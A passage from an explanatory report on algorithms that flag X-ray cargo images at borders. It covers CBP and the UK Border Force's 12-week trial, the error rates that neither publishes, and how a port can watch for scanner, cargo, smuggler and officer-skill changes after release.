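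As of mid-2026, CBP was introducing some algorithms while still asking companies what else they could offer. None of these accounts gives the software's error rates or compares officers' performance with and without it. Sandia had finished an algorithm four years earlier, so writing the software was probably not the slowest part. Connecting it to scanners from different manufacturers and showing that it helps officers may have taken longer.

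### The UK's 12-week proof of concept

The UK's Border Force has published accounts of an earlier stage. Its X-ray images were stored in several incompatible structures, so they first had to be indexed and standardised. *Increasing automated detection capabilities at the UK border* describes how six suppliers then used the images to develop three tools. One looked for hidden compartments and false floors, another for specific contraband or hidden people, and the third for unusually dense areas, such as a lead panel that might block the X-rays.

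Zaizi, one of the suppliers, writes that the models detected contraband and highlighted suspicious areas in the 12-week project. The government account says that all three showed "strong operational potential" at a demonstration day. Neither gives error rates, the number of test images or the reading time, or compares officers' results with and without the tools. Zaizi's claims of less work and better accuracy are expectations.

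Twelve weeks would be too short to measure real finds, because officers at the example port would make only about 28 in that time. But it would be long enough to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and run a small reader study. Border Force also hopes the software will reduce false alarms and unnecessary inspections, so it needs to know the current rates to tell whether they fall.

The later port trials could have filled some of these gaps, but the government's account doesn't include their results. Zaizi still describes tests in live environments as a future step.

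### Watching for change after release

Good test results apply to the scanners, goods, smugglers, software and officers that the port had at the time. Each of these can change.

| Change | Warning sign | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New or repaired scanner | Scores on ordinary traffic shift on one machine | Run the software in shadow mode on that machine and reset its threshold |
| New goods | Flags jump for one tariff code or route | Have officers read all such images, search a sample and label the results |
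| Smugglers adapt | Police or officers keep finding one method that the software scored low | Rerun the software's stored images for that method, search similar loads and add test items |
| Model update | The new version disagrees with the old one on the same images | Review the disagreements before release, and keep the old version ready |
| Officers lose practice | They find fewer test items when the flags are off | Schedule regular reading without flags, and retrain where needed |

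Scanner changes will be common in the US. In February 2025, 101 of the 153 large systems that CBP planned for land ports were not yet fully operational. GAO reports that CBP may start installing scanners at more crowded southwest crossings in 2028, if a fix for interference with radiation detectors passes its tests.

A change can do harm while appearing to help. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score at the example port by 0.3 standard deviations. The software would then find 118 items a year instead of 140, but managers might think it had improved, because false alarms would fall from 4,990 to about 2,600 a year and the hit rate would rise from 2.7% to 4.4%. The port can detect the shift without searching anything, because one day's scores are enough to show that the average has moved.

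Adaptation by smugglers is harder to recognise. Officers may be finding less because smugglers have given up on the port or because they have learned to get past its checks. If test items and inland seizures show no loss of sensitivity, the first explanation becomes more likely. When officers discover a new method, the port should search old images for the same pattern, because earlier loads may have got through.

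The port should keep a fixed set of images and run every new version of the software on it before release. It can then run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one and review only the images on which they disagree. In its statement of work, DHS asks for "a continually learning and improving system". If that means software that changes by itself between releases, the version in use will differ from the one that passed the tests. CBP could get the same benefit from numbered versions that it tests and installs every few months.

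Officers may lose practice even if the software works perfectly. If it clears 70% of images, they see far fewer ordinary loads and may become less sure of what a normal one looks like. New officers may never have read images without flags. The port should test how well every officer group reads images without the software before it goes live, and repeat the test at least once a year. The port will depend on those skills whenever the software fails or a stopping rule takes effect.
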